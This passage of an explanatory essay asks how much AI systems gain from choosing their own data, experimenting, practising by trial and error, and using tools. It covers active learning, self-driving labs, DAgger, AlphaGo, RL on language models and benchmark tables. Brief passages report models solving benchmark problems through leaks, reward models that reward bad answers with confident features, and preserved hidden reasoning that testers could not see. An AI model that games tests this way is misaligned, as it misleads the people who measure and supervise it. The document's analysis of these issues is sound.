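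Some of the earlier successes may have come from weak comparisons. *Deep Active Learning for Computer Vision* (2022) notes that reported scores for random choice differ widely between papers, and that one method beat random choice in its inventors' tests but lost to it in another group's. In *Navigating the Pitfalls of Active Learning Evaluation* (2023), networks trained on randomly chosen images did better than earlier papers had reported for random choice. The paper also found that a popular rule, which picks the images whose predicted labels are most uncertain, sometimes did much worse than random choice.

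Many of these methods also have settings that users must choose in advance. A researcher with a fully labelled test set can try several values and report the best, but a company doing the same would have to pay for the labels it hoped to avoid buying. *Does Deep Active Learning Work in the Wild?* (2023) varied one such setting on eight problems and found that, when the best value wasn't known in advance, choosing data at random often beat most of the methods.

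Even when active learning works, the examples one model chooses may be less useful to a different kind of model, as Settles warns. This matters if a company plans to replace its model every year. The examples a model is least sure of are also sometimes oddities, and learning about them does little for its accuracy on ordinary cases. That complicates Gwern's argument that a learner should concentrate on what it predicts badly.

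The deep-learning studies date from 2019 to 2023 and are mostly about image classifiers, so they are weak evidence about today's much larger models. But they undermine the idea that a system reliably gains a large advantage by choosing its own data. Gwern cites the threshold result, but few real problems are as simple as the one it covers.

### What an experiment can settle

So far, choosing data has only saved labels. In questions about cause and effect, it can provide information that no amount of watching would.

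Imagine a laboratory in which half the mice carry a certain bacterium. Of the mice that carry it, 80% have inflamed joints, and of those that don't, 20% do. Perhaps the bacterium causes the inflammation, or perhaps inflammation lets the bacterium grow. If half the mice have inflamed joints to begin with, and the bacterium then grows in 80% of those and 20% of the others, the figures come out exactly the same:

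| | Inflamed | Not inflamed |
|---|---|---|
| Carries the bacterium | 40% | 10% |
| Doesn't carry it | 10% | 40% |

A million more mice would give you more precise percentages but no hint about which explanation is right. To find out, you could give the bacterium to mice chosen at random. Statisticians write *do*(bacterium) for setting something deliberately, as opposed to noticing it:

P(inflamed | *do*(bacterium)) = 80% if the bacterium causes inflammation, and 50% if inflammation causes the bacterium.

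If 16 of 20 treated mice become inflamed, that result is about 47 times as likely under the first explanation as under the second (1.6¹⁶ × 0.4⁴). A result near 50% would leave open a third explanation, that something else, such as the mice's diet, causes both. You could test the second explanation against the third by inflaming some joints and checking for the bacterium.

Statisticians can tell cause from effect by observation alone if every cause has a proportional effect and the random variation is equally large in every variable. However, they can rarely be sure that these conditions hold.

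Like Silver and Sutton's argument about contact with reality, this shows that somebody has to run experiments, but not that the AI has to. If a journal has already published the mouse experiment, a system can learn the answer by reading about it. It needs a new experiment only if nobody has done a suitable one.

### Learning to experiment from other people's records

A system that has only read about experiments might be bad at designing them. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, using a small network that learned by copying recorded behaviour and took no actions of its own during training.

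Each problem had five variables, A to E, whose hidden causal links changed from one problem to the next. The network could first set variables and see how the others responded. Then it had to make a chosen variable as large as possible. In the recordings, an expert program set each variable once, worked out the links and took the best action.

The researchers removed every recording in which D affected E, even indirectly, then tested the network on problems in which E depended most strongly on a path through D. The network still came close to the best possible score. It also matched the expert's choices more often than simpler rules did, such as repeating whatever had produced the highest value before or acting on correlations alone. In a version with ten variables, five of them relevant, it correctly experimented on combinations of variables it had never seen tested.

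The network did much worse when it could only watch the variables in a new problem instead of setting them. It also needed varied training recordings. When these covered only 195 patterns of links instead of the original 1,277, the network did poorly on new patterns.

Lampinen and colleagues also tested a 70-billion-parameter language model trained only to predict text. In a text-based game, one feature (colour, shape or texture) determined which object earned a reward, and the model could identify that feature by changing one at a time. Its prompt contained four worked examples, which covered only two of the three features. The model could apply the same strategy to the third feature, but only when the examples included explanations or step-by-step reasoning.

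These results support LawZero's plan to train its Predictor on records of what various agents did, at least for small, tidy problems. They also partly answer the objection that a system has to practise experimenting to get good at it. But the recordings came from an expert who had experimented, and in a new problem someone still had to set the variables. The network did this itself, though a person could have followed its instructions and reported the results. Lampinen and colleagues expect that systems that learn from their own actions will generally develop more robust strategies.

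### Laboratories that choose their own experiments

*Self-driving laboratories* are a more practical test. In these laboratories, software chooses an experiment, machines carry it out, and the software uses the result to choose the next one. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) describes the choice as picking the experiment with the highest score:

score = expected usefulness of the result + η × expected information − λ × cost − κ × risk.

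The weights η, λ and κ determine how much information, cost and risk count. In the mouse example, examining another untreated mouse provides no information about the direction of causation. Treating one provides about 0.07 bits on average, if the two explanations start out equally likely.

Adesiji, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs*, reviewed 42 studies that measured how much this helps, mostly in chemistry and materials science. Their main measure is the *acceleration factor*:

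acceleration factor = experiments the comparison method needed / experiments the software needed.

Across the studies, random choice needed a median of 6 times as many experiments to find a good material as software that chose its own experiments, with a range of 1.3 to 100 times. The ratio tended to be higher when there were more settings to adjust. The highest came from a simulated search for better metal films, in which the software needed 100 steps to match 10,000 random ones.

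Most of these studies compared the software with random choice or a regular grid, which is not how a good chemist chooses experiments. Of the 33 acceleration factors that Adesiji and colleagues list, only two involve human choices. In one, the software found the best temperature in 10 trials, while people needed 13 or 14. The other is 1.3, for the speed of random search relative to a human. Neither comes close to showing a sixfold gain over an expert.

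A larger comparison used recorded results from a chemical reaction with ten adjustable features. Fifty expert chemists and fifty runs of the software each chose up to 100 experiments. The chemists' yields were 15% higher over the first five experiments, but the software had overtaken them on average by the fifteenth. The software found the best conditions within 50 experiments, which none of the chemists did. This suggests that experts' knowledge helps most at the start and that keeping careful track of results helps more later.

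The savings from an earlier "robot scientist", which studied yeast chemistry, depend heavily on the comparison. Settles reports that its materials cost a hundredth as much as those for random experiments, and a third as much as those for always running the cheapest experiment.

The advantage also fades in long searches. The best of n random experiments has an even chance of being in the top 1 − 0.5^(1/n) of all possible results, which is the top 7% after 10 experiments and the top 0.7% after 100. Random choice gradually catches up because there is less room left for improvement. In the studies that Adesiji and colleagues reviewed, the software's lead in the quality of results usually peaked after 10 to 20 experiments per adjustable setting.

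The acceleration factor counts experiments, so it excludes any time robots save by working through the night. It measures the value of choosing experiments well, and a chemist who follows the software's suggestions should get most of that value. Robots might still have an advantage if they repeat a procedure more exactly, because noisy measurements greatly increased the number of experiments needed for the most complicated problems in Adesiji and colleagues' simulations.

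### How much autonomy each kind of choice needs

"Choosing its own data" covers several activities, most of which need little or no power to act:

| Choice | What the system produces | Power to act that it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Picking from a pool of labelled examples | A list of examples to train on | None outside its own training |
| Asking for a label | A question about an existing example | Only the ability to ask |
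| Inventing an example to label | A new image, sentence or mixture | Only the ability to ask, if a person can make sense of the example |
| Running an experiment | A procedure to carry out | None if a person carries it out; otherwise, control of the equipment |

People cannot always label the examples a system generates. Settles describes a 1992 neural network that was learning to read handwriting and generated characters for people to label. Many were hybrids that no human reader could recognise. A laboratory instrument avoids this problem because it can measure an unfamiliar mixture as easily as a familiar one.

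Autonomy makes much difference only for experiments, and even there most of the work is calculation. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) divides a self-driving laboratory's cycle into steps: represent what is known, select an experiment, write the protocol, carry it out, analyse the data and update the model. Only carrying out the protocol requires handling materials. A query-answering system could do the other steps and print the protocol for a technician, who could refuse to carry it out if it were dangerous.

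The cost of this arrangement is the delay each time the system waits for a person, but the system can ask for several experiments at once. *Active Learning Polynomial Threshold Functions* (2022) treats the number of rounds as a scale that runs from a single round, in which the learner can't react to anything, to one round for every question. In the glue example, k evenly spaced tests divide the remaining range by k + 1, so you can trade tests for rounds:

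| Rounds | Tests in each round | Total tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 999 | 999 |
| 2 | 31 | 62 |
| 3 | 9 | 27 |
| 5 | 3 | 15 |
| 10 | 1 | 10 |

Testing in two rounds avoids nearly 94% of the tests that a single round would take. A technician who runs a batch of nine tests each week would finish in three weeks, using only 17 more tests than the fully adaptive method.

In real problems, it is harder to know which tests belong together in a batch. Settles mentions a 2008 study in which standard selection rules often did much worse than random choice when they picked examples in batches without planning ahead. One likely reason is that the highest-scoring examples resemble one another, so the first label makes the rest nearly redundant. A system that works through a technician therefore needs to be better at planning batches than one that can see each result before it chooses the next test.

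## What trial and error adds to learning from recorded examples

Through trial and error, a system can learn about the world from experiments and about its own mistakes from practice. Recordings of experts rarely contain such mistakes. The best-known weakness of learning from these recordings, called *imitation learning*, is that small errors can add up over a long task.

### How small errors grow

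Suppose a program learns to steer by copying a human driver. In the situations the driver met, it picks the wrong action with probability ε at each step. One wrong action puts it on rough ground that the driver never crossed, and if it never finds its way back, every remaining step costs 1. Over T steps, the average cost is about

ε × (1 + 2 + … + T) ≈ εT² / 2,

which is 5 when ε is 0.001 and T is 100. A program that recovered from each mistake at once would pay only εT, or 0.1.

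In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2010) showed that the total error from copying an expert can grow with the square of the task's length, T. Their upper bound on this added error is T²ε, which is 10 in this example and 40 for a drive twice as long.

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) proposed a remedy called DAgger. An expert drives first, and the program learns to copy the expert. Then the program drives, and the expert records the right action for each situation the program gets into. The program trains again on all the recordings so far, and the process repeats. Because the program keeps leaving the road, the recordings soon include plenty of examples of how to get back onto it.

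The guarantee for this kind of training is

extra cost ≤ u × T × ε.

Here ε is the error rate in situations the program itself reaches, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost if the expert takes over afterwards. When the expert can recover within a step, u is about 1 and the extra cost is at most 0.1. On a cliff road, where one mistake can ruin the rest of the drive, u may be as large as 100, and the limit on the extra cost rises back to 10. Practice therefore helps most where mistakes can be corrected, which is also where it is safest to let a program that is still learning practise.

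Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game whose track floats in space. A program that only copied a human player kept falling off, and more laps of human driving didn't help because the laps were nearly all alike. With DAgger, the program stopped falling off after 15 rounds of about 1,000 examples each. In *Super Mario Bros.*, the expert always jumped well before reaching an obstacle, so a program that copied it often got stuck against one. With DAgger, the program learned to get free. DAgger helped much less with reading handwritten words, where misreading one letter has little effect on reading the next. Accuracy rose from 83.6% to 85.5%.

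In DAgger, the expert supplies the right action for situations that the learner's own behaviour produced, so the learning is supervised and uses no rewards. A query-answering system could learn the same way if a person followed its directions while an instructor noted the better choices, whereas RL uses a score instead of an instructor.

### When copying is enough

More recent theory is kinder to imitation. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, studied programs that train with *log loss*, a penalty that grows as the program gives less probability to the expert's action. Suppose a program has to pick one of N possible policies after seeing n demonstrations. If each step can earn up to 1, the older analysis and the new one put the shortfall from the expert at the order of

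T² × ln N / n and T × ln N / n.

If the total reward for the task is at most 1, the new figure no longer depends on the number of steps, T. With a million policies and 1,000 demonstrations, the shortfall is about 0.014, ignoring constants, whether the task takes 100 steps or 10,000. A longer task gives a wrong policy more chances to go wrong, but this is offset because a longer demonstration gives it more chances to disagree with the expert.

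These results assume that the expert always does the same thing in the same situation, that the program applies one rule throughout the task, and that the set of policies includes the expert's own. Under those conditions, Foster and colleagues proved that an expert's corrections during practice bring no further improvement in general. They also trained imitators on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, and the imitators fell no further behind the expert as the task got longer. Their results for text generation were similar but less clear.

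The DAgger experiments probably did not meet the last condition. The racing program applied a simple linear formula to a tiny image, which could hardly reproduce a human's driving. In the Mario experiment, the expert had access to the game's internal state and could simulate the future exactly, while the imitator had only features of the screen. A large network with all the information its expert has may need much less practice than those programs did. Foster and colleagues still expect imitation to be unstable in some real applications, and even perfect imitation only matches the expert.

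### Go with and without human games

Go programs have far surpassed the human experts they learned from. To build AlphaGo, Silver, Huang and colleagues trained a network on 30 million positions from human games until it predicted the human move 57% of the time (*Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, 2016). They then had a copy of the network play against earlier versions of itself, with a reward of 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. After this training, the copy won more than 80% of its games against the original.

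AlphaGo also searches ahead through possible sequences of moves, and this search worked better when the network trained only on human games suggested the candidate moves than when the RL-trained network did. The researchers explain that people choose a varied set of promising moves, while RL concentrates on the single best one.

Self-play also made up for a shortage of data. When the researchers trained a network on human games to predict the winner, it memorised the games, with an average squared error of 0.19 on those games and 0.37 on new ones. When they used 30 million positions from separate self-play games instead, the error was 0.226 on the training positions and 0.234 on new ones. The network still learned by ordinary supervised learning, but only self-play could supply that many games.

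Silver and Hassabis (2017) announced AlphaGo Zero, which used no human games. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes how training started with a network that played at random. Before each move, the program searched ahead and usually found a stronger move than the network alone would have chosen. Training then adjusted the network to choose the moves the search had found and to predict the eventual winner. The improved network made the next search stronger. After three days and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol.

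That score overstates the benefit of doing without human games, because AlphaGo Zero also had a better network design. When the researchers trained several designs on the same data, two of the changes each added about 600 points on the Elo scale, where a lead of 200 points means winning about 75% of games. For a fairer comparison, they trained a network with AlphaGo Zero's design to predict expert moves. This network was stronger at first and remained better at predicting human professionals' moves, but AlphaGo Zero beat it within the first 24 hours of training.

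A larger AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days, came top of a tournament between versions:

| Player | Used human games? | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero | No | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Master | Yes, before self-play | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Lee | Yes, before self-play | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Fan | Yes, before self-play | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Zero's network without search | No | 3,055 |

AlphaGo Master had the same network design and learning method as AlphaGo Zero, but it used hand-designed features as well as human games, so its lower rating doesn't show that the games did harm. The table shows that a Go program can do without human games, and that searching ahead added more than 2,000 points to the finished program's rating.

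### Why Go suited self-play

AlphaGo Zero was given the exact rules of Go, so it could simulate any sequence of moves and score the final position without error. Losing a game used up only computing time. The program finished about 19 games a second over its three days of training. A person playing ten games a day would need more than 1,300 years to play as many. The program always had an opponent of about its own strength, so wins and losses were both common and each result was informative.

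Few jobs outside games have all these advantages. A program that learned to run a hospital ward by trial and error would have no exact rules to simulate, and its early mistakes would hurt people. Silver and colleagues say their method applies most directly to games in which one side's gain is the other's loss and both sides can see the full state of the game.

As with a chess program, the system could do all of this practice without being able to affect the outside world. The Go results are therefore strong evidence that reinforcement learning can produce better answers than imitation, but they give no reason to let the finished system act without approval.

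### Rewarding a language model for right answers

Language models start with a great deal of knowledge from recorded text, so they don't have to learn everything through RL. Gwern's warning about using RL from scratch applies especially to text. A Go player has about 250 legal moves at each turn, and a game lasts about 150 moves, which allows roughly 10³⁶⁰ sequences. A model that builds an answer from 1,000 pieces of text, choosing each from 100,000 options, has 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible answers. If it began by choosing at random, it would practically never produce a correct proof to learn from.

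Developers apply reinforcement learning (RL) to a *base model*, which has finished pretraining, or to a version that has had some further training on examples. The model writes out its reasoning and an answer to a maths problem, and a program compares the answer with the known solution. For a programming problem, the program runs the model's code against a set of tests. The model receives a reward of 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. OpenAI's o1 was among the first large uses of this method. In 2025 DeepSeek-R1 became the first model with freely available weights to match o1. DeepSeek also showed that RL could work on a base model without first training it on worked examples.

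In one common version of the method, the model tries each problem several times, and training compares the attempts with one another:

adjustment for an attempt ∝ (its reward − average reward) / spread of the rewards.

If one attempt in eight succeeds, the average reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.33, so the successful attempt gets a weight of about +2.6 and each failure about −0.4. The model becomes more likely to write solutions like the successful one. If all eight attempts fail, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing. A model that solves a problem 2% of the time will fail all eight attempts in 85% of groups.

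### Whether this adds ability

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, asked whether such training teaches a model to solve new problems or only makes it more consistent on problems it could already solve. They gave base models and their RL-trained versions many tries at each problem and counted a problem as solved if any try succeeded. Researchers call the share of problems solved in this way *pass@k*, where k is the number of tries. If a model succeeds with probability p on each try, then

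chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

A model that is right only 2% of the time will succeed at least once in 256 tries with a probability of 99.4%. An invented example with two problems shows how RL can raise the usual score while reducing the number of problems a model can solve:

| | Base model | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| Problem A, one try | 2% | 90% |
| Problem B, one try | 2% | 0% |
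| Average, one try | 2% | 45% |
| Average, 256 tries | 99.4% | 50% |

The base model overtakes the trained one at 35 tries.

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems with pictures. The trained models were well ahead on the first try, but the base models caught up and usually overtook them after tens or hundreds of tries. On 30 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, one base model solved 23. Its RL-trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In a sample of programming problems, a trained model solved 20, and its base model solved 19 of those. Making the trained models' output more random helped only a little.

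Some correct AIME answers could be lucky guesses, because the answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999 and 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems, after removing problems whose answers were easy to guess. They found that the base model produced at least one sound solution for five of six problems, leaving out one unclear case, and the trained model did so for four of six. The sample is small, but the programming results support the finding, because a lucky guess will almost never pass a full set of tests.

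The evidence that RL *removes* ability is weaker than the evidence that it adds little. Yue and colleagues compared six RL methods on the same base model. With 256 tries at problems the models hadn't trained on, the six scored between 67.0% and 69.7%, while the base model scored 69.1%. On an easier set, all six did slightly better than the base model. A clear loss appeared only when training with one of the methods went on for longer:

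| Training steps | Solved on one try | Solved in 256 tries |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Yue and colleagues also argue that the trained models' solutions were already present in the base models, because the solutions had low *perplexity* under the base model. Perplexity is 1 if a model gives every piece of a text a probability of 1, and it rises as the text becomes less predictable. The evidence is weak, partly because they sampled only two problems. A low perplexity also doesn't make an answer likely. An answer of 1,000 pieces with a perplexity of 1.1 has a probability of about 10⁻⁴¹. Because any particular long answer is improbable, the relevant measure is how often the model would produce *some* answer with the same idea, which perplexity doesn't show.

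If their conclusion is right, it supports Barak's view that most of a model's intelligence comes from prediction on recorded text. A company with a good base model and an automatic way to check answers could often get a solution by sampling many times. A person who asks a question once and can't check the answer would much prefer the model that was also trained by trial and error.

### Reliability over several steps

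The distinction between ability and reliability matters less when a task has many steps. Suppose a model must get ten steps in a row right to finish a job. At 2% per step, its chance of finishing is 0.02¹⁰, or about one in 10¹⁷, which is too low for any practical number of retries to help. At 90% per step, it finishes 35% of the time. RL that only raised the success rate on each step could therefore make the job feasible.

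If someone checked each step separately, however, a model with a 2% success rate per step would need about 50 tries per step on average, or about 500 for all ten steps. Whether prediction alone is enough for long tasks may therefore depend on how easily someone can check partial results.

Even for a single problem, what counts as a new ability is partly arbitrary. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that random text would eventually contain the right solution, given an astronomical number of tries. They count a problem as within a model's reach if the model solves it within a practical number of tries, typically 128 to 1,024. By that standard, RL adds an ability if it raises a success rate from one in a billion to one in ten, even though the model could already have produced the solution in principle.

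*Distillation*, in which a model learns from the written solutions of a stronger one, extended what a small model could solve. A small model trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions solved considerably more problems than its base model, however many tries each had. Distillation is learning from recorded examples, so in this comparison imitation added more than trial and error did. But DeepSeek had trained the teacher with RL, and the teacher was also much larger, so it is hard to say how much of the student's gain originated in trial and error. Either way, the result is encouraging for query-answering systems, because they could learn from records of another system's attempts without making any of their own.

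The dispute continued in 2026, when *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) took the opposite side. A curriculum is a planned order of training tasks, often from easier to harder, and it might help by making successes frequent enough to learn from. If a model solves a problem once in a million tries, only about one group of eight attempts in 125,000 will contain a success, so training on that problem directly is impractical. If practice on easier problems raises the rate to one in 100, about one group in 13 will contain a success, and ordinary RL can then improve it further.

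Yue and colleagues blame the RL methods of the time for the lack of new ability, and leave open whether other methods could add it. Those methods rarely explored far from what the base model would have written, and they gave the model only one chance to answer before scoring it. Yue and colleagues suggest that models might discover more if they could act repeatedly in an environment and respond to the results. This is close to Silver and Sutton's case for learning from experience, but Yue and colleagues didn't test it. Their results are uncertain evidence about the largest models of late 2026, because the mathematics models they tested had at most 32 billion parameters and got far less RL.

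### What training by reward costs

A reward of 0 or 1 carries at most one bit of information, however long the attempt. Each attempt provides the full bit when the model succeeds half the time, but only about 0.14 bits on average when it succeeds 2% of the time. In the comparison of six methods, an attempt could be up to 8,192 pieces of text long. A recorded solution of that length would have given the model a correct next piece to learn from at every position.

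At each training step, the models tried 128 problems eight times each. Over 450 steps, they made 460,800 attempts and generated as much as 3.8 billion tokens, while the rewards provided at most 58 kilobytes of information. Even that little information can be useful, because ten bits are enough to pick one strategy out of about 1,000, and a base model may already contain a good strategy that it seldom uses. The small amount of information helps explain why RL is better at selecting among things a model can already do than at teaching it many new facts.

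AlphaGo Zero learned much more from each game than who won. Its search produced an improved set of move probabilities at every turn, which gave the network a detailed target for each position. Most language models have no equally reliable way to look ahead from the middle of a proof and find the best next sentence. Where a program can check each line of a proof, training can assign credit to individual lines much more precisely.

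The gains in the experiment also slowed quickly. The first 150 steps raised the share of new problems solved on one try by 14.9 percentage points, and the next 300 added only 3.2. On the training problems, the score continued to rise, from 26.1% to 42.5%. There were only 2,000 of them, so each came up about 29 times, and much of the later improvement was probably specific to them. A larger and more varied set might have prolonged the gains.

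Making more attempts didn't reliably help either. One of the six methods, DAPO, needed about three to six times as many attempts per step as the others. It scored highest on the training problems, at 31.4%, but its 26.5% on new problems was lower than the scores of three other methods. All six were still more than 40 percentage points below what the base model could reach with 256 tries, so a better method could improve the results considerably.

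Whether RL training is worthwhile depends on how often people will use the model. Suppose training raises the success rate on a type of question from 2% to 90%, and an automatic checker rejects wrong answers. The base model needs 50 tries per question on average and the trained model about 1.1. If training took 460,800 attempts, the trained model would have to answer about 9,400 questions to save that many, ignoring the extra computation needed to adjust the network. A firm with a few hundred such questions would do better to sample from the base model.

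### Answers that nobody can check automatically

No program can score a legal brief or a marketing plan as exactly as a sum. Developers often train a second model to predict which answers people would prefer and use its prediction as the reward. Errors in that model can then become lessons. Suppose a language model writes a good brief 2% of the time, and the scoring model approves every good brief but also 1% of the bad ones. The approved briefs are then made up of

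0.02 × 1 = 2.0% good and 0.98 × 0.01 ≈ 1.0% bad,

as shares of all attempts. About a third of the rewards go to bad briefs, even though the scoring model is right 99% of the time. If the bad briefs that win approval have something in common, such as a confident tone, training will make that feature more frequent. Exact checkers reduce this problem but don't eliminate it, since a maths problem can reward a right answer that follows from bad reasoning.

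Foster and colleagues point out that for many tasks, such as grasping an object with a robot hand, it is easier to show the right behaviour than to write a reward for it. The same may be true of legal briefs. A lawyer who corrects a system's draft is doing roughly what the expert does in DAgger, which is to provide the right action in a situation the learner produced. A query-answering product could collect many such corrections in ordinary use. These would teach it to write as well as the lawyers who correct it, which would satisfy many customers, but not much better.

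A developer could go further and reward the system for results in court, but these arrive slowly and depend on much besides the brief. A better style of brief might, for example, raise the chance of winning from 50% to 55%. A firm would need about 1,560 cases with each style, or 3,120 in total, to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference by the usual statistical standard, whereas AlphaGo Zero finished 3,120 games in less than three minutes.

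## Whether control over computation and tools gives better answers for the money

A developer pays for training once, but a model also uses computation every time it answers a question. It can reason for longer, look something up or run a program before it replies. A query-answering system can do all of this while leaving every action to its user, so studying these methods helps to show how much of an agent's advantage comes from acting rather than from extra computation and tools.

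### Paying for each extra step

Early neural networks usually did the same amount of computation for every input, however easy it was. In 2016 the computer scientist Alex Graves published a method that lets a network decide when to stop. After each step the network produces a number for how ready it is to answer, and it stops once these numbers add up to about 1. Training then minimises, roughly,

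error + τ × number of steps,

where τ is a charge for each step. Without the charge, the network would have no reason to stop early.

Suppose the network's chance of a right answer is 50% after one step, then 70%, 80%, 85% and 87% after each further step. If a step is worth running only when it adds at least four percentage points, the network should stop after four steps, because the fourth adds five points and the fifth would add only two. On an easy question that it gets right 98% of the time after one step, it should stop after that step.

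Current language models do something similar by writing out their reasoning. Each *token*, a piece of text often shorter than a word, adds a step of computation, and the model continues until it is ready to answer. Many products also have an effort setting that makes the reasoning longer or shorter.

The benefit of extra computation varies widely between tasks. Schneider (2025), in *Generative to Agentic AI*, reports a gain of more than 35% on a set of abstract puzzles when the effort setting went from none to high. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, reasoning models had only a slight advantage and used far more computation. Schneider suggests that the training data probably included similar questions, so the models could answer by association.

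A system can also write several answers and choose among them, by majority vote if it has no way to check them. If a model gets a yes-or-no question right 60% of the time, with independent errors, a vote among three answers is right 65% of the time and a vote among eleven is right 75% of the time, so eleven times the computation raises accuracy by 15 percentage points. If the model were right only 40% of the time, a vote among three would lower accuracy to 35%. Answers from one model tend to share mistakes, so the real gains are usually smaller. More elaborate searches save computation by dropping weak answers early, but they need a good way to judge incomplete answers.

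### What tools add

To use a tool, a model writes a request, such as a search phrase or a few lines of code, in an agreed format, and the scaffold returns the result.

The clearest comparisons come from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions that are hard even for specialists and shouldn't be answerable with a quick internet search. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are one model with different safeguards, gives scores with and without tools. The tools were web search, web page fetching and code execution. *Section 6*, a copy of an earlier Anthropic table, gives the same comparison for four older models. LLM Reference's *HLE With Tools* repeats the figures the Chinese company DeepSeek published for its own model.

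| Model | Without tools | With tools | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 42.7% | 60.0% | 30% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40.0% | 53.1% | 22% |
| GPT-5.4 | 39.8% | 52.1% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.4% | 51.4% | 13% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 56.8% | 64.7% | 18% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 56.6% | 63.6% | 16% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 57.8% | 63.8% | 14% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 60.9% | 65.0% | 10% |

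Tools helped every model, but among the Claude models they helped the stronger ones less. Opus 4.6 gained 13 points and Fable 5.1 gained 4. The newer models may be able to answer more questions without searching, or searching may not help with the questions they still get wrong. Fable 5.1 without tools also did better than Opus 4.6 with them, so on this test a better model helped more than web access. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the September 2026 announcement of the company's flagship model, reports a score of 57.2% with tools and none without them. That is lower than Fable 5.1's score without tools, though the two companies may have run the test differently.

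The gain from tools was smaller still in research mathematics. On 49 problems from papers posted in June 2026, Anthropic reports scores of 91.33% without tools and 93.88% with them, over four runs per problem. The difference is five correct attempts out of 196, which could easily be chance.

Tools matter much more when the answer is a fact that the model has never read. BrowseComp tests whether a system can find obscure facts on the web, and OpenAI reports scores between 87% and 92% for four leading models. OpenAI's table does not include models without web access, which would have little chance on many of the questions. Dividing the search among several agents raised Claude Opus 4.6's score slightly, from 83.73% to 86.57%, according to Anthropic.

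Those figures were corrected after a better detection program found more cases in which the model had solved a problem in an unintended way, three in the single-agent run and eleven in the group's. When Anthropic blocked the leaks and ran the eleven again, the group still got eight right. Anthropic also blocks websites that discuss Humanity's Last Exam and marks an answer wrong if the model seems to have copied it from one of them. Scores with tools are less certain than scores without them, because an answer obtained through a leak that the testers miss counts as correct.

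### The same model with a better memory

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that come without instructions. The ARC Prize foundation, which runs the test, made sure that people could solve all of them. The score depends partly on how many moves a system needs compared with people. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for one model with two scaffolds, called harnesses. The *Standard harness* is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep. The *Provider Adapter harness* also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and uses *compaction*, which shortens a long conversation so that the model can continue.

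| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% for $26,098 | 98.6% for $17,332 |
| High | 54.8% for $40,705 | 99.9% for $18,817 |
| Low | 17.5% for $38,166 | 98.0% for $21,298 |
| None | 35.2% for $49,791 | 96.7% for $23,457 |

The best scores were 62.7% and 99.9%. With the Standard harness, the run at maximum reasoning effort also cost about half as much as the run with none, so more reasoning per move saved money overall. With the Provider Adapter harness, the effort setting hardly affected the score. Much of the extra reasoning in the Standard harness may have gone into repeating what the model had already worked out.

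OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) supports this explanation. OpenAI examined why an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had done badly. The official harness threw away the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest part of the game's record once it passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and used compaction, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% and the model wrote a sixth as much text, so it scored about 17 times as many points per token. OpenAI had an interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize's runs with Astra later showed the same pattern.

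The gap is strong evidence that memory makes a system better and cheaper. We can infer little from it about the value of acting, because the model could make the same moves in both harnesses. It also doesn't show the value of letting a model control its own memory, since the Standard harness already let Astra choose its notes, and OpenAI's programmers switched on the features that made the difference. The gap doesn't measure progress between models either. *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, an article on the technology news site TNW, points out that many people had compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. TNW had made the same comparison in its own coverage.

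ARC Prize adds that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world. The better memory also makes the system harder for people to supervise. The notes in the Standard harness are visible, but even ARC Prize's testers couldn't see the reasoning that the Provider Adapter preserved.

### Cost per correct answer

A higher score may not be worth its price. A simple measure of efficiency is

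cost per correct answer = average cost of an attempt / share of attempts that are correct.

This example uses Fable 5.1's scores on Humanity's Last Exam and invented prices of 10 cents per question without tools and 25 cents with them.

| | Cost per question | Correct | Cost per correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without tools | $0.10 | 60.9% | $0.16 |
| With tools | $0.25 | 65.0% | $0.38 |

By this measure, the system without tools is more than twice as efficient. But a buyer who already has it would want to know what each *additional* correct answer costs, which is the extra 15 cents divided by the extra 4.1 percentage points:

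0.15 / 0.041 ≈ $3.66.

Tools are worth buying if replacing a wrong answer with a right one is worth more than $3.66, which is probably the case for a tax adviser but not for someone settling a bet.

Using tools only on hard questions is cheaper. If the system could get the whole gain by using them on only the 40% of questions where its confidence was lowest, the average cost would fall to 16 cents, and each additional correct answer would cost about $1.46.

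### Fixed sequences and free-running agents

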